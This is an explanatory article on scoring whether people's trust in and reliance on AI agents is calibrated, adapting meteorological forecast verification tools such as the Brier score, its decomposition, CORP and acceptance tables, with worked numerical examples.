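# Scoring whether human trust in AI agents is calibrated, using forecast verification tools

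## What does it mean for trust in an AI agent to be calibrated?

Researchers who study how people work with machines call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. The idea grew out of studies of autopilots, ship navigation and industrial control, and researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). Calibration has a closely related meaning in meteorology, where a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on many days is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of them. Forecast verification compares forecasts with what later happened and scores their calibration and other qualities. Researchers can use the same scores to grade a person who relies on an AI agent, because that person is in effect forecasting that the agent's work is correct.

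*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that plans towards goals, carries out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. An agent may create files, take actions on the web or delegate to other agents. Developers build agents by giving a general-purpose model access to tools. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers among these tools, and gives the example of Manus, an agent that searches the web, writes software and makes online purchases.

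A person using an AI agent usually states a goal in ordinary language and then sees only part of the agent's work, such as a plan, some requests for permission, and a finished result. An agent's wrong action may already have overwritten a file or charged a card by the time the person sees it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until someone uses it. So the person has to decide, often quickly and with little evidence, which of the agent's actions and results to accept.

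### Trust and reliance

People use "trust" to mean both what they believe and what they do. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that later work still starts from, separates the two. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour. The review borrows a chain from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent trust from leading to reliance. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

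People also use AI that they don't trust. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) draws on interviews with students who thought poorly of AI's accuracy, especially in mathematics, but used it anyway because it was available at two in the morning and nobody would judge them for asking. Measuring these students' trust by how often they used AI would overstate it.

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as separate concepts but measure them in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users follow the system's predictions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, criticize trust questionnaires because they record a broad impression of a system, and recent evidence suggests that such impressions do not show whether people accept right advice and reject wrong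 advice in individual cases.

Scoring therefore needs separate measurements of trust and reliance, and a narrower meaning of trust than Lee and See's. Trust here means a person's belief about how likely the agent's work is to be correct. Reliance is what the person does with the work: accept it, check it, change it, reject it or interrupt the agent. One of the older definitions that Lee and See collect is close to this sense of trust, because it ties trust to the subjective probability that a person assigns to future events. Lee and See thought people also base trust on how a machine works and what its designers intended. A probability leaves this out, since someone can rate an agent's output 95% likely to be correct while disliking both, but it can be checked against whether the work was correct.

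### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe two kinds of failure, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation when its capability doesn't justify it. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have worked well, as some paper mill operators did with automatic controllers. Both failures depend partly on how well trust matches the automation's capability, and Lee and See use three properties to describe that match.

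"Trust in Automation: Designing for Appropriate Reliance" defines calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in automation and the automation's capabilities. Its diagram plots capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. On the diagonal, trust equals capability, which leads to appropriate use. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and points below it represent distrust, which may lead to disuse. These outcomes aren't certain, because time and effort also affect whether people use the automation.

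Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. On the diagram, it compares ranges of trust and capability rather than single points. Resolution is good when a range of capability maps onto an equally wide range of trust. It is poor when a wide range of capability maps onto a narrow range of trust, so that large changes in what the machine can do barely change the person's trust.

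Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the machine or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, a programmer might trust an agent to rename variables but not to change the payment code. With low functional specificity, the programmer has one level of trust for the whole agent. Temporal specificity is high when trust follows moment-to-moment changes in the agent's capability, and low when trust reflects only its capability over the long run.

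St. John, Manes and Osga argued for something similar in 2002 in *A “Trust But Verify” Design for Course of Action Displays*, while designing displays for military air controllers. They used the example of a car's proximity alarm. Fresh oil on a road lengthens the stopping distance, so an alarm whose algorithm ignores oil may fail to sound when it should. Drivers can't predict every failure of the alarm, but a driver who sees the oil can predict this one and watch the road more closely. They called this conditional trust and paired it with checks that vary in depth, from a glance when conditions are good to a thorough look when they are not.

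The same distinctions appear in law under other names. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) interprets the rules and guidance on AI in New York's courts as requirements for how lawyers rely on AI. The duty to understand a tool's limits requires calibration, and the duty to verify in proportion to the task requires functional specificity, which presupposes that the lawyer knows where the tool is weak. Williams complains that the evidence a lawyer would need to meet either duty, such as error rates for particular legal tasks, mostly does not exist.

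"Resolution" has a related but different meaning in meteorology than in this literature. *Forecast verification*, a reference website that meteorologists maintain, defines it as the ability of a forecast to sort events into groups with different frequencies of outcome. Suppose an agent gets 90% of its text edits right and 50% of its database changes, and a user puts the chance of success at 72% for every text edit and 68% for every database change. Lee and See would call that poor resolution, since a 40-point difference in capability produces only a 4-point difference in trust. A forecaster would call the resolution as good as those two groups allow, because the cases marked 72% and 68% have very different success rates. The forecaster would instead fault the gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, which meteorologists call reliability. That gap is easier to fix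 than poor resolution in the forecaster's sense, because anyone with the agent's record can replace 72% with 90% and 68% with 50%.

### From forecasts to reliance

Carrying the forecasters' tools over to agents takes a translation of each part of a forecast.

| | Weather forecasting | Work from an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Rain falls tomorrow | This piece of work is correct |
| Forecast as a probability | "70% chance of rain" | The person's stated confidence |
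| Forecast as yes or no | "Rain" or "no rain" | The person accepts or rejects the work |
| Outcome | What the rain gauge shows | What later proves true of the work |
| Base rate | How often it rains there | The agent's accuracy over the cases scored |

The two forecast rows separate trust from reliance. Stated confidence, the probability a person gives that a particular piece of work is correct, directly measures trust in the narrow sense. Acceptance measures reliance, which depends on more than belief. For example, a person who thinks a command is 95% likely to be right may still refuse it if a mistake would wipe a disk. Treating acceptance as a forecast is still useful because accepting work is what lets errors through, and because far more people click "approve" than write down a probability.

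Whether an agent's work was correct is harder to observe than rainfall, though meteorological observations also contain errors. Some mistakes are visible in the work, such as an invented citation, which a lawyer can look up and find doesn't exist. Williams contrasts these with omissions, such as a controlling precedent that the tool missed. Nothing in the document points to an omission, so the only way to find it is to redo the work. A scorer who marks work as correct because nobody has complained will count many such omissions as successes.

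### What counts as one case

A weather forecast is for a particular place and day, but an agent's work has no such built-in unit. One case could be a single action, such as running a command or sending an email, a plan that the person approves before the agent begins, or the finished task. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar distinction for trust itself, which may concern one decision, one type of interaction, one type of AI or AI in general. Trust can be scored only when it concerns something with a definite outcome, so "I trust this agent" has to be restated as a claim about particular pieces of work.

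Single actions are hard to use for scoring trust because it is often unclear whether an action was correct, even though actions are numerous and are often what the person rules on. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, for example, each case was one permission prompt for one command. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) has an agent state its confidence, from 0 to 100, with every action. It scores each number against the final success of the whole task, on the grounds that long tasks have many valid routes and several different actions may be right at any point. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that whether a step achieved its local goal may depend on later events. For example, deleting a temporary folder is fine unless a later step needs it. These papers deal with agents' confidence in themselves,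 but a human forecasting whether an action will be correct faces the same problem.

A user whose confidence is calibrated for each step of a task can also be miscalibrated for the task as a whole. Suppose a task has 20 steps that must all be right, and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others. It will then get the whole task right only about 67% of the time (0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times). A user who is rightly 98% confident of each step will be overconfident by 31 points if they apply the same figure to the finished task. Real steps are not independent, and agents sometimes recover from their mistakes, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 67%, but the main risk is clearly overconfidence. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) observes that one failed step often ruins the whole task, however confident the agent was in the rest. It compares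 using the last, the lowest or the average step confidence as the single figure for the task. With 19 steps at 99% and one at 40%, the average is 96% and the lowest is 40%.

An agent can carry out a sound plan badly, so "the plan was good" and "the task came out right" are separate events. A person could judge one very well and the other poorly.

The best unit to score depends on the purpose. Finished tasks usually have the clearest outcomes, but they provide few cases, and their outcomes come too late to prevent damage. A scorer should not mix units. If each task contributes 20 actions and one final result, the pooled score will mostly describe the actions. *Forecast verification* similarly warns that pooling unlike cases in weather data hides differences in performance and biases the result towards the most common cases in the sample.

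### Why the right average is not enough

The simplest test of calibrated trust would compare people's average confidence in the agent with how often it is right, but a person can pass this test and still be no help in catching the agent's errors.

Suppose the earlier agent, which gets 90% of its text edits and 50% of its database changes right, does 100 of each. It makes 60 mistakes and is right 70% of the time overall. Ana is 70% confident in every piece of work, while Ben is 90% confident in each text edit and 50% confident in each database change. Both have an average confidence of 70%, which equals the agent's accuracy. Each has time to check 60 pieces of work. Ana has no reason to check one piece before another, so she picks at random and can expect to find 18 of the 60 mistakes. Ben checks only database changes and can expect to find 30. The user who said 72% and 68% would also check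 only database changes and could expect to find as many mistakes as Ben, even though that user's confidence is much further from the agent's accuracy on each type of work.

Ana's estimates are also calibrated, since 70% of the work she called 70% likely to be correct was correct. Forecasters call this kind of estimate a climatology forecast. It gives the long-run frequency every day, regardless of current conditions, and *Forecast verification* states that such a forecast has no resolution. On Lee and See's diagram, Ana's trust in the agent as a whole falls on the diagonal, but plotting each type of work separately shows two errors that cancel in the average. She undertrusts the text edits by 20 points and overtrusts the database changes by 20.

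*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI for lay users, argues that when stakes are high, users need to recognise when a system does well or badly and adapt accordingly, and that shifting their average level of trust does not achieve this. A useful score therefore has to distinguish Ana from Ben. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome, does so. Over these 200 pieces of work, Ana scores 0.21 and Ben scores 0.17, where lower is better.

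## What do reliability, resolution and uncertainty measure?

Ana's Brier score was 0.21 and Ben's was 0.17. The user who said 72% for text edits and 68% for database changes scored 0.202, almost as badly as Ana, although that user's ratings separated the two types of work and Ana's didn't. A single score can't show this difference, so forecasters split the Brier score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty.

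### The Brier score and honest reporting

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the score in 1950. For N pieces of work, it is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pₜ − yₜ)²

The pieces of work are numbered t = 1 to N, and Σ means the sum over them. The user's stated confidence in piece t is pₜ, and yₜ is 1 if that piece was correct and 0 if it wasn't. A stated confidence of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if the piece is correct and 0.81 if it isn't. The score runs from 0 to 1. Brier's original formula counts the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so its scores are twice as large.

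Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that scoring would tempt forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", because working out which forecast will score well is often easier than working out the weather. The remedy is a proper score, which forecasters can't improve, on average, by stating anything other than what they believe. A score is strictly proper if any other forecast would score worse on average.

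The proof is short. Suppose a user believes that a piece of work has probability q of being correct, but states p. With probability q the squared error will be (1 − p)², and with probability 1 − q it will be p². The score the user should expect is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The user's stated probability p doesn't affect q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q, so the expected score is lowest when the user states what they believe. A user who believes 0.8 expects a score of 0.16 from saying 0.8, 0.17 from saying 0.9 and 0.20 from saying 1. If the score were the distance between p and y, without squaring, the same user would expect 0.32 from saying 0.8 and 0.20 from saying 1, and could lower their expected score by exaggerating.

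However, the penalty for a small error is very small. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, points out that a probability that is off by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the Brier score on average, whatever the true probability. This matters for accurate agents, because being 99% sure of actions that are right 95% of the time adds only 0.0016, even though the person expects one error in a hundred and gets five.

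The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, penalizes errors near 0 and 1 much more heavily than the Brier score, and the penalty is infinite when a forecaster gives zero probability to something that then happens. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) give an example from a comparison of four sets of solar flare forecasts. The Brier score ranked the Korean Space Weather Agency above Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193), but the logarithmic score ranked the Korean agency last, with an infinite penalty. A user who was 100% confident in one piece of work that turned out to be wrong would also get an infinite penalty, so the Brier score is more practical for people's stated confidence.

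As *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes, meteorologists scored human forecasters this way long before computers produced forecasts, and the score does not depend on whether a person or a machine supplied the probability. *PredictaBoard* (2025) applies the Brier score to a closely related task, in which software predicts whether a language model will answer a question correctly.

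### Splitting the score into three parts

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the three-part split in 1973. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a much shorter derivation than Murphy's by comparing the user's forecasts with two other sets of forecasts for the same work.

Suppose the user states only K different levels of confidence, where Pₖ is the k-th level. The user assigns Pₖ to nₖ pieces of work, of which oₖ are correct, so the observed frequency at that level is fₖ = oₖ/nₖ. The base rate ō is the share of all N pieces that are correct.

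Take any group of work in which a share f is correct, and give every piece the same confidence c. The mean squared error for the group is

f(1 − c)² + (1 − f)c² = (c − f)² + f(1 − f)

This is the equation from the proof above, with an observed frequency in place of a belief. Now apply it to the work at level k, using three different values of c:

- The user's own figure, Pₖ, gives (Pₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ).
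- The observed frequency, fₖ, gives fₖ(1 − fₖ). This is the recalibrated forecast, the figure the user should have stated for that group.
- The base rate, ō, gives (fₖ − ō)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ).

Averaging over all levels, with each level weighted by its share of the work, nₖ/N, produces three Brier scores: B(user), B(recalibrated) and B(base rate). The term fₖ(1 − fₖ) appears in all of them, so it cancels when one is subtracted from another:

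Reliability = B(user) − B(recalibrated) = Σ (nₖ/N)(Pₖ − fₖ)²

Resolution = B(base rate) − B(recalibrated) = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − ō)²

Uncertainty = B(base rate) = ō(1 − ō)

The formula for uncertainty comes from treating all N pieces as one group. Taking reliability, subtracting resolution and adding uncertainty leaves B(user), because the other scores cancel. Therefore

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

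Reliability measures how much the user's score worsens because the probabilities they state differ from the actual success rate in each group of work. Despite the name, a high value is bad. Resolution measures how much the score improves because the user sorts the work into groups with different success rates, whatever probabilities they state for those groups. Uncertainty is the score a user would get by stating the agent's overall accuracy for every piece of work. It is highest, at 0.25, when half the work is correct, and falls to 0.0475 when 95% is correct.

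### A user who rates 100 tasks

Suppose a user rates 100 finished tasks, using three levels of confidence. The agent got 70 of them right, so the base rate is 0.7.

| Stated confidence | Tasks | Correct | Observed frequency | Adds to reliability | Adds to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 48 | 0.8 | 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.006 | 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 18 | 0.6 | 0.3 × 0.1² = 0.003 | 0.3 × 0.1² = 0.003 |
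| 0.5 | 10 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001 | 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 0.7 | 0.010 | 0.018 |

Uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.210, so the Brier score is 0.010 − 0.018 + 0.210 = 0.202. The squared errors add up to 10.2 for the tasks rated 0.9, 7.5 for those rated 0.7 and 2.5 for those rated 0.5. Dividing their total, 20.2, by the 100 tasks gives the same score.

Forecasters often restate the result as skill, the fraction by which the user improves on the base-rate forecast. Here the skill is 1 − 0.202/0.210, or about 0.04, so the user did only about 4% better than someone who said 0.7 every time. All of that advantage comes from the ten tasks rated 0.5, because at the other two levels the gain in resolution and the loss in reliability cancel exactly. If the user had said 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the Brier score would have been 0.192 and the skill about 0.09.

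Two other users rating the same 100 tasks show how widely reliability and resolution can diverge. One gives every task 0.7. The other can tell the agent's successes from its failures but is underconfident, and gives 0.6 to every task the agent got right and 0.4 to every task it got wrong.

| User | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
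| Says 0.9, 0.7 or 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.210 | 0.202 |
| Says 0.6 if correct, 0.4 if not | 0.160 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.160 |

The timid user has by far the worst reliability but the best Brier score. Checking everything rated below 0.5 would catch all 30 of the agent's mistakes. The timid user is a counterexample to the belief that a low Brier score shows good calibration, which Hoessly lists as a common misconception.

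Comparing scores between agents can also mislead, because the uncertainty term depends on the agent's accuracy. Someone who always says 0.95 about an agent that is right 95% of the time scores 0.0475, which is far better than any score in the table but takes no judgement. In Hoessly's simulations, predictions that were all 0.1 too high had a median score of 0.064 on one set of cases, while perfect predictions on a harder set scored 0.168. The skill score partly corrects for this, but a low one doesn't prove that a user is a poor judge. If every task had the same 70% chance of success and nothing visible set them apart, 0.7 would be the best available answer each time.

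### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots stated confidence on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. For the user who rated 100 tasks, it has three points: (0.5, 0.4), (0.7, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.8). If the user were perfectly calibrated, all three would lie on the diagonal. They lie 0.1 below it, so the user was overconfident by 10 percentage points at every level. Lee and See's diagram of trust and capability has trust on the vertical axis instead, so overtrust is above the diagonal.

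A horizontal line at the base rate, 0.7, also shows resolution. Reliability is the average squared vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, and resolution is the average squared vertical distance from the points to the horizontal line, with each point weighted by its number of tasks. A point closer to the diagonal than to the horizontal line improves the user's score relative to the base-rate forecast. Only the point for the ten doubted tasks is closer to the diagonal, and the other two are equally far from both lines.

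The user who always says 0.7 has a single point, where the diagonal and the horizontal line cross. The timid user has one point at (0.4, 0) and another at (0.6, 1), so the line joining them is much steeper than the diagonal. A steep line is a sign of underconfidence, because the agent's success rate varies more than the ratings do. A line flatter than the diagonal means the ratings are too extreme.

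The points alone don't show how many tasks each one represents. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) warn about this in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, and analysts usually add a bar chart of the counts underneath. Without it, a reader can't tell that the point at 0.9 represents six times as many tasks as the point at 0.5.

Brier published an early comparison of this kind in a table that grouped 85 rain forecasts into five bands. Rain followed only half of the forecasts in the top band, which ran from 80% to 100%. Brier concluded that the forecaster could tell wet days from dry ones to some extent but should adjust the scale, and the user with 100 tasks needs the same advice.

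### Why the choice of bins changes the result

The calculation so far relies on the user repeating the same few confidence figures. Someone who sets a slider anywhere from 0 to 100 may never give the same number twice. Each level then contains one piece of work, its observed frequency is either 0 or 1, and resolution equals uncertainty, so any user would appear to separate correct from incorrect work perfectly. To avoid this, analysts group nearby figures into bins, treat each bin as one level, and use the average confidence in the bin as Pₖ.

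Binning creates its own errors. Suppose an analyst puts the 100 tasks into two bins, one for confidence of 0.5 or lower and one for higher confidence. The upper bin holds 90 tasks, with an average confidence of 0.833 and an observed frequency of 0.733. Reliability is still 0.010, but resolution falls from 0.018 to 0.010 because the bin combines tasks rated 0.9 with those rated 0.7. The three parts now give 0.210 instead of the true score of 0.202. If the analyst puts tasks rated 0.5 in the upper bin instead, all 100 tasks share one bin and resolution drops to zero.

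Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe show in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that the full score also includes the variance of the forecasts within each bin, minus twice their covariance with the outcomes. In the example with two bins, adding these two terms gives 0.210 + 0.008 − 0.016 = 0.202 again. With 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperature, they found that the three-part sum exceeded the true Brier score by up to 25% when they used only a few bins.

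Specialists disagree about where the corrections belong. Stephenson and colleagues add them to resolution, which restores it to 0.018 in the example. Siegert's method of subtracting scores includes them in reliability, which lowers it from 0.010 to 0.002, so the same user with the same bins can have a different reliability depending on the convention. Asking users to choose from a short list of probabilities avoids the problem, because their answers don't need binning. Early studies of human weather forecasters did this, with probabilities such as 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9.

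### How CORP removes the choice

When users can state any number, the data can determine the bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, show why this is useful. They drew reliability diagrams for one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins, and the three diagrams differed drastically. Bins with equal numbers of forecasts were also unstable, typically because many identical forecasts fell at the edge of a bin. Stated confidence is likely to cause the same problem because people favour round numbers.

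Their method, CORP, makes one assumption: as stated confidence rises, the true frequency of correct work does not fall. It then finds the set of recalibrated probabilities that fits the outcomes best under that assumption, a technique known as isotonic regression. The procedure is simple:

1. Sort the work by stated confidence and calculate the observed frequency at each distinct value.
2. Wherever a higher confidence has a lower observed frequency than the value before it, merge the two groups and give both their joint frequency.
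3. Repeat until the frequencies never fall.

The remaining groups are the bins. For the user with 100 tasks, the observed frequencies of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 already rise with confidence, so no groups need merging.

Suppose instead that the user had split the 30 tasks rated 0.7, rating 10 of them 0.65, of which 7 were correct, and the other 20 0.75, of which 11 were correct. The observed frequency then falls from 0.70 to 0.55 as confidence rises, so CORP merges the two groups and gives all 30 tasks their joint frequency of 0.6.

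CORP then subtracts scores as Siegert does. Miscalibration is the user's score minus the recalibrated score, discrimination is the base-rate score minus the recalibrated score, and uncertainty is the base-rate score. Miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty always equals the user's score exactly, and neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the three terms equal Murphy's if observed frequency never falls as confidence rises, so the original 100-task example still gives 0.010, 0.018 and 0.210.

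When the observed success rate falls as stated trust rises, the two methods can disagree sharply. Suppose a user says 0.4 for every correct task and 0.6 for every incorrect one. Murphy's resolution is 0.210, the highest possible, because all the tasks in one group succeeded and all the tasks in the other failed. CORP merges the two groups and gives a discrimination of zero. CORP's result is more sensible for trust in an agent, since this user would accept the bad work and reject the good. Murphy's resolution is still useful, because an analyst who saw a high resolution with zero discrimination would know to check whether the user had misread the scale.

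The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs what the paper calls the world's leading ensemble system, yet its rain forecasts for Niamey scored 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always stating the base rate. Their miscalibration was 0.066 and their discrimination 0.044. Statistical correction improved the score to 0.232. It cut miscalibration to 0.018 but also reduced discrimination to 0.030. Despite scoring worse than the base rate, the original forecasts separated wet days from dry ones better than the corrected ones did.

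Small samples still limit the accuracy of CORP's estimates, and its uncertainty bands assume that the cases are independent. In simulations, its estimates were more accurate than those from ordinary bins in almost every setting. Using very few bins was slightly more accurate when the true frequency barely changed with confidence.

### What expected calibration error leaves out

Machine-learning papers usually report a different number, expected calibration error, which *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) describes as still the most commonly used measure of calibration. In the standard version, which Guo and colleagues applied to neural networks, the analyst divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width and finds the absolute difference between average confidence and observed frequency in each bin. The error is the average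 of these differences, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. For the user with 100 tasks, every difference is 0.1, so the error is 0.10.

This is Murphy's reliability without the squaring. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) gives a squared version with the same form as Murphy's term. Neither version includes a counterpart to resolution, so the three users rank in the reverse of their Brier score order. The user who always says 0.7 gets a perfect 0, the one with three levels gets 0.10, and the timid user who recognised every mistake gets 0.40.

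Machine-learning researchers know about this flaw. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) warns that forecasters can optimise the measure by always predicting the observed frequency, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends splitting a proper score instead. The flaw matters more for people than for software. Researchers usually report a neural network's accuracy along with its confidence, which gives readers some idea of how useful the network is. When users rate their confidence in an agent's work, the accuracy figure measures the agent's performance, not the users' judgement. Training users to reduce their expected calibration error could therefore teach them to give the agent's average accuracy as their confidence every time.

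Expected calibration error also depends on the bins. The user who said 72% for text edits and 68% for database changes was 18 points too low on the first and 18 too high on the second. With ten equal bins, the two figures fall into separate bins and the error is 0.18. With five, they share the bin from 0.6 to 0.8, where average confidence and observed frequency are both 0.70, so the error is zero. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that opposite errors can cancel within a bin.

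Newer estimators such as *V-ECE* (2026) replace the bins with a fitted model, but they still measure only calibration. Switching to the Brier score's reliability term doesn't solve the binning problem. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) explains that when all the stated probabilities differ, an analyst can't calculate this term from a finite sample without combining cases, for example with bins or isotonic regression. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* calls the term free of binning, but that is true only of its definition.

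### Information lost through grouping and recalibration

Murphy's resolution shows how well a user's ratings separate the work, but not how well they could have. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, add this comparison. Let S be the stated confidence, C the frequency of correct work at that level of confidence, and Q the probability that a piece of work is correct given everything the user could see. Then

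Brier score = average of (S − C)² + average of (C − Q)² + average of Q(1 − Q)

The term with S and C measures miscalibration and is the same as Murphy's reliability. The term with C and Q is the grouping term, which measures the information lost when a user gives the same rating to pieces of work that have different chances of success. The remaining term is the irreducible error, which nobody could reduce by using only what the user saw. The grouping term and the irreducible error add up to Murphy's uncertainty term minus his resolution term.

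In their example, the event has a 90% chance in half the cases and a 10% chance in the other half, and the forecaster always says 50%. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the grouping loss is 0.16. The same split explains the scores of the three users who rated text edits and database changes, if they could see only the type of work.

| User | Miscalibration | Grouping loss | Irreducible | Brier score |
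|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (always 70%) | 0 | 0.040 | 0.170 | 0.210 |
| Says 72% or 68% | 0.032 | 0 | 0.170 | 0.202 |
| Ben (90% or 50%) | 0 | 0 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

Recalibration can remove only miscalibration. It would turn the forecasts of the user who said 72% and 68% into Ben's, but it could not improve Ana's. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado confirmed this on simulated data, where they knew the true probabilities. Recalibrating three sets of forecasts brought miscalibration close to zero and left the grouping loss almost unchanged. A model with access to more information had a much smaller grouping loss, and rounding the forecasts to a few values increased it. Giving users a short list of confidence levels removes the need for bins, but it may therefore force them to give the same rating to work they could tell apart.

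The grouping loss can easily be larger than the miscalibration. Of the 60 tasks that the user rated 0.9, 48 were correct. Suppose 40 of the 60 were of a kind the agent gets right 95% of the time, and 20 were of a kind it gets right half the time. Because the user didn't distinguish between them, the grouping loss would be 0.027, nearly three times the miscalibration of 0.010. The reliability diagram would look the same as before.

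Recalibration can also make forecasts worse when there is little data to learn from. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recalibrated several models' forecasts on German Credit, a standard dataset of loan applicants, and tested them on new cases. Recalibration improved a logistic regression's logarithmic score from 0.73 to 0.55, but worsened a random forest's from 0.52 to 0.63. Correcting a user's confidence from a short record carries the same risk, so the corrected figures need testing on work that wasn't used to make the correction.

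Combining people's ratings can lose information too. In another of their examples, two forecasters each say either 0.25 or 0.75, and each is perfectly calibrated. The event never happens when both say 0.25 and always happens when both say 0.75, so the average of their forecasts is miscalibrated. If two reviewers rated an agent's work like this, a manager who kept only the average would be underconfident whenever they agreed.

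The main difficulty with this split is that nobody can observe Q directly outside simulations. An analyst has to estimate it, for example from the agent's success rate on each type of task, and a rough division into types will reveal only part of the grouping loss. What counts as irreducible also depends on what the user can see. A user who reads only the agent's summary has less information than one who opens the files and runs the tests. Unlike tomorrow's rain, which is uncertain for every forecaster, a finished piece of work is already correct or incorrect, so a thorough enough inspection could in principle reduce the irreducible part to zero.

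## How can a yes-or-no acceptance be scored?

When users approve an agent's command, merge its change or send its work back, they give only a yes or a no. Meteorologists have scored yes-or-no forecasts since the 1880s. To apply their methods here, an analyst needs to know whether the user accepted each piece of work and whether it was correct. If a user edits the work before using it, the analyst can count that as rejecting the original version.

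### Two ways to split the record

Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, started from the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes, which gives the share of cases with each combination of the two. They split it in two ways:

share with this forecast and this outcome = share with this forecast × share of those with this outcome

share with this forecast and this outcome = share with this outcome × share of those with this forecast

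In the 100-task example from the previous section, 48 tasks were both rated 0.9 and correct. There are two ways to calculate this 48%. Splitting by forecast multiplies the share of tasks rated 0.9 (60%) by the share of those that were correct (80%). Splitting by outcome multiplies the share of tasks that were correct (70%) by the share of those rated 0.9 (69%).

The split by forecast leads to reliability and resolution. It suits someone who receives work this user has approved and wants to know how likely it is to be right. The split by outcome leads to discrimination, which is how differently the user treats correct and incorrect work. It suits someone who wants to know how likely the user is to stop the agent when it makes a mistake.

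### The acceptance table

Suppose the user accepts every task they rated 0.7 or higher and rejects the rest.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 66 | 24 | 90 |
| Rejected | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The 24 incorrect tasks that the user accepted are cases of over-reliance, and the 4 correct tasks that the user rejected are cases of under-reliance. The hit rate, H, is the share of correct work that the user accepts, here 66/70, or 94%. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of incorrect work that the user accepts, here 24/30, or 80%. The Peirce skill score is H − F, which is 0.14 here. It is 1 for a user who accepts all the correct work and none of the incorrect work, and 0 for a user who accepts both kinds at the same rate.

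If the user raises the bar and accepts only tasks rated 0.9, the picture changes.

| | Accepts at 0.7 or higher | Accepts at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct work accepted (H) | 94% | 69% |
| Incorrect work accepted (F) | 80% | 40% |
| Peirce skill score | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Accepted work that is correct | 73% | 80% |
| Rejected work that is correct | 40% | 55% |
| Right decisions | 72% | 66% |

The Peirce score doubles, although the user's beliefs about the tasks are the same. The gap between the success rates of accepted and rejected work shrinks from 33 points to 25, because the stricter user rejects a lot of correct work along with the incorrect. The share of right decisions, meaning correct work accepted plus incorrect work rejected, also falls. Someone who accepted everything without looking would be right 70% of the time, more often than the stricter user, but would stop none of the agent's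 30 mistakes.

The figures for accepted and rejected work also depend on the agent's accuracy. Suppose the user with the lower bar moves to an agent that is right 95% of the time, and still accepts 94% of its correct work and 80% of its incorrect work. Then 84% of the work the user rejects will be correct, up from 40%. An analyst who saw only that figure might conclude that the user's judgement had become much worse.

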